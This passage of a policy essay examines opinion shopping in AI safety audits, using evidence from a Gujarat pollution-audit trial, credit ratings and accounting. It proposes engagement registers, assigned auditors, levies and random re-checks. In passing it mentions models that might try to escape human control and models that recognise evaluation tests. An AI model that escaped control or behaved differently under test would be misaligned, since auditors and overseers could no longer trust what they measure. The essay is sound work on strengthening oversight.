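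Factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one. For a common measure of organic pollution in water, that would be roughly 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Yet the share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. The largest cuts came from the dirtiest factories, which still exceeded the limit afterwards. These factories risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

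The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the fall, and the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are given less weight. The researchers think those readings were genuine.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed, but two results offer clues. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors also reported more accurately at factories under the old system if another of their clients had recently been re-checked. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another, because without re-checks a factory could bribe an assigned auditor, and if factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would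 remain valuable despite the re-checks.

AI audits differ from the Gujarat trial in two main ways. The engineers there could measure the same chimney again and get close to the truth, but no instrument measures whether a model would try to escape human control. A second team can still repeat particular tests, check logs and confirm who could download a model's weights, so re-checking would work best for those parts of an audit. The Gujarat regulator also had real power, and had cut off electricity or water at about one factory in ten in the year before the trial. A developer that faces no consequences for an unfavourable opinion has little reason to respond to it, even if it is truthful.

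### Forms of opinion that invite shopping

When an audit has a single cut-off, a company just short of it can gain a lot by finding a slightly more lenient auditor. Credit ratings show that adding grades doesn't remove this incentive, because the company can then shop for the next grade up. Publishing the measurements, as suggested earlier for bunched grades, helps more. An auditor can round a borderline case up to a pass without lying, but to improve a published count such as "2 successes in 40 attempts", the auditor would have to falsify it, and a second team could catch that.

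Showing the company a draft privately helps correct facts and protect secrets. It becomes dangerous when the company can see the conclusion and then cancel the audit, as borrowers could with credit ratings. Some AI companies have negotiated rights over publication that have the same effect. An auditor can prevent this, while still letting the company dispute the draft, by getting paid in advance and having the contract require a published conclusion once the work has begun, even if it is only a disclaimer.

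If a company dismisses its auditor without disclosing it, readers can't make the adjustment in the first table, from 91 per cent to 57 or 14. In 2002, when Lennox wrote, British companies didn't have to notify the London Stock Exchange that they had changed auditors. American companies had to disclose the change promptly, along with disagreements and any modified opinions from the previous two years, and the outgoing auditor often had to notify the regulator separately. Opinion shopping still occurred under the American rules, but investors could react to the disclosures. An earlier study that Lennox cites found that share prices fell when a company revealed a disagreement with its departing auditor.

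### Disclosure and assignment

A public record of every engagement is the easiest remedy for opinion shopping in AI audits. Each entry should appear when the developer signs the contract and list the auditor, the claims under audit and the expected date of the conclusion. If the engagement ends early, both sides should publish their reasons. California's planned register of AI auditors would be a natural place for these entries.

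The companies that signed the White House accord are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, so some of the selection will soon be complete. They could still disclose which firms they approached and whether they discussed likely findings with any of them. Without that information, a register would not show whether a developer had asked four auditors how they would treat a known weakness and hired the one that gave the most favourable answer.

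The board committees that the accord requires could help if they had to approve any change of auditor and explain it publicly. Lennox's results suggest that such committees notice opinion shopping. The results also suggest that resignations are worth monitoring, so a developer should disclose when a committee member leaves soon after opposing an auditor's dismissal.

Forcing companies to change auditors every few years is more popular than it deserves to be. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, but auditors still invented readings because each factory chose its next auditor. The PCAOB considered compulsory rotation for American companies and dropped it in 2013. One objection was that a company could disguise opinion shopping as a required change.

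Assigning auditors addresses the cause of opinion shopping more directly. If a regulator or an independent body draws the auditor from a list of qualified firms, no firm wins clients by being lenient. Developers would have legitimate objections to some auditors, such as one that also advises a rival. They should be able to raise these objections, but the assigning body should rule on them and publish its reasons. If developers could veto auditors freely, each could remove the strictest one from a short list.

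### Who pays, and who controls access

The central fund in Gujarat stopped auditors' pay from depending on whether the factory was satisfied, and it paid them enough to take the measurements. A levy on frontier developers could do both, and the body that collects it could set the auditor's fee before anyone knows the result.

The Business Index's *OpenAI and Anthropic Fuel the Rise of AI Safety Auditing* (2026) notes that it is awkward for developers to pay the people who grade them. But changing who pays may help less in AI auditing than in pollution auditing. METR takes no payment for its work at Anthropic but still depends on the company for access, which it values more than payment. A developer can punish a critical evaluator by not inviting it back, or by giving the next project to a friendlier team. An evaluator whose reputation and research depend on seeing unreleased models has reason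 to worry about that, whoever pays it.

The body that assigns auditors therefore also needs some power over access. In a voluntary scheme, a developer could commit to admitting whichever qualified auditor the body chose for the next three years. In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum and dozens of other signatories asked for protection against retaliation, freedom to publish and direct access to company boards, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Those conditions would protect an evaluator during a project but would do less to protect its chances of getting the next one.

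### A second auditor and an inspector

The same letter asked each lab to admit evaluators with different perspectives and specialities. Whether a second auditor helps depends on who controls the results. With the same error rates as in the first table and independent mistakes, the possibilities are:

| Arrangement | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass | Share of passes that are safe |
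|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 90% | 20% | 91% |
| Two auditors, and the developer publishes the better result | 99% | 36% | 87% |
| Two auditors, and both must pass the system | 81% | 4% | 98% |

A second audit makes a pass much more trustworthy if the developer has to disclose both results, but less trustworthy if it can hide one. Requiring a pass from both auditors also means that almost one safe system in five fails, so a board might prefer to see both reports and ask the auditors to explain any disagreement. The second audit will add less trust if both auditors use tests that the model recognises.

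Re-checking a random fifth of the findings, as in Gujarat, costs far less than re-checking them all and still makes a false report risky. If an auditor softens ten findings, there is about an 89 per cent chance that the second team will re-check at least one of them. The auditor mustn't know in advance which findings will be re-checked.

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit equivalent of the PCAOB for AI. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could read an auditor's working papers and ask why a finding rated serious in October was rated minor in December, which no customer could do.

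Inspectors find problems but evidently don't stop opinion shopping. Over one three-year period, PCAOB inspectors concluded that in 15 per cent of the audits they examined, the auditor had lacked enough evidence for its opinion on internal controls. Newton and colleagues found successful opinion shopping in years when the PCAOB was already inspecting audits. An inspector for AI would be more effective if it also kept the register, assigned the auditors and ordered the re-checks, although a body with that much power would need to be independent of the developers.

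### The shortage of competent auditors

One objection to assigning auditors by lottery is that few organisations can audit a frontier developer. OpenAI's first phase of embedded assessments involves four, and they specialise in different risks, so some questions may have only one good candidate. A lottery could send an expert on biological weapons to examine a model's attempts to escape, or leave a developer waiting a year for a qualified team.

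Assigning auditors by lottery still helps when qualified auditors are scarce, though the shortage is a reason to run a separate lottery for each speciality. Suppose a speciality has two qualified auditors, a strict one that passes 20 per cent of unsafe systems and a lenient one that passes 60 per cent. If developers can choose, they will all hire the lenient one, and 60 per cent of unsafe systems will pass. Without training any new auditors, a fair draw would reduce that share to 40 per cent.

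When only one auditor is qualified, a developer can't shop among experts, but it can still seek out an incompetent auditor. An auditor that doesn't know how to get past a safeguard will find nothing wrong with it and can honestly give a clean opinion. Minimum qualifications, which the White House accord lacks, would help prevent this, but overly strict ones would protect existing firms and prolong the shortage of qualified auditors.

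More auditors won't necessarily mean better audits either. Newton and colleagues found the most opinion shopping where competition was strong, while Nam Ho's *Competition in the Market for Assurance Services* (2019) found that audit quality was highest at an intermediate level of competition. Both results come from accounting, where every licensed firm meets the same basic standard. AI auditing probably has too little competition now, but a regulator that rushed to license dozens of firms and let developers choose among them could make audits worse.

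Brundage and colleagues suggest that specialists form consortia to cover everything a frontier audit requires. That would make better use of scarce skills, but if every biosecurity expert joins the same consortium, nobody will be left to check its biosecurity findings. At least one qualified team, perhaps at a government institute, should stay out of each audit so that it can re-check a sample of the findings. Registering engagements, paying in advance and promising to publish a conclusion require no additional auditors, so developers could accept those terms in the contracts they sign now.
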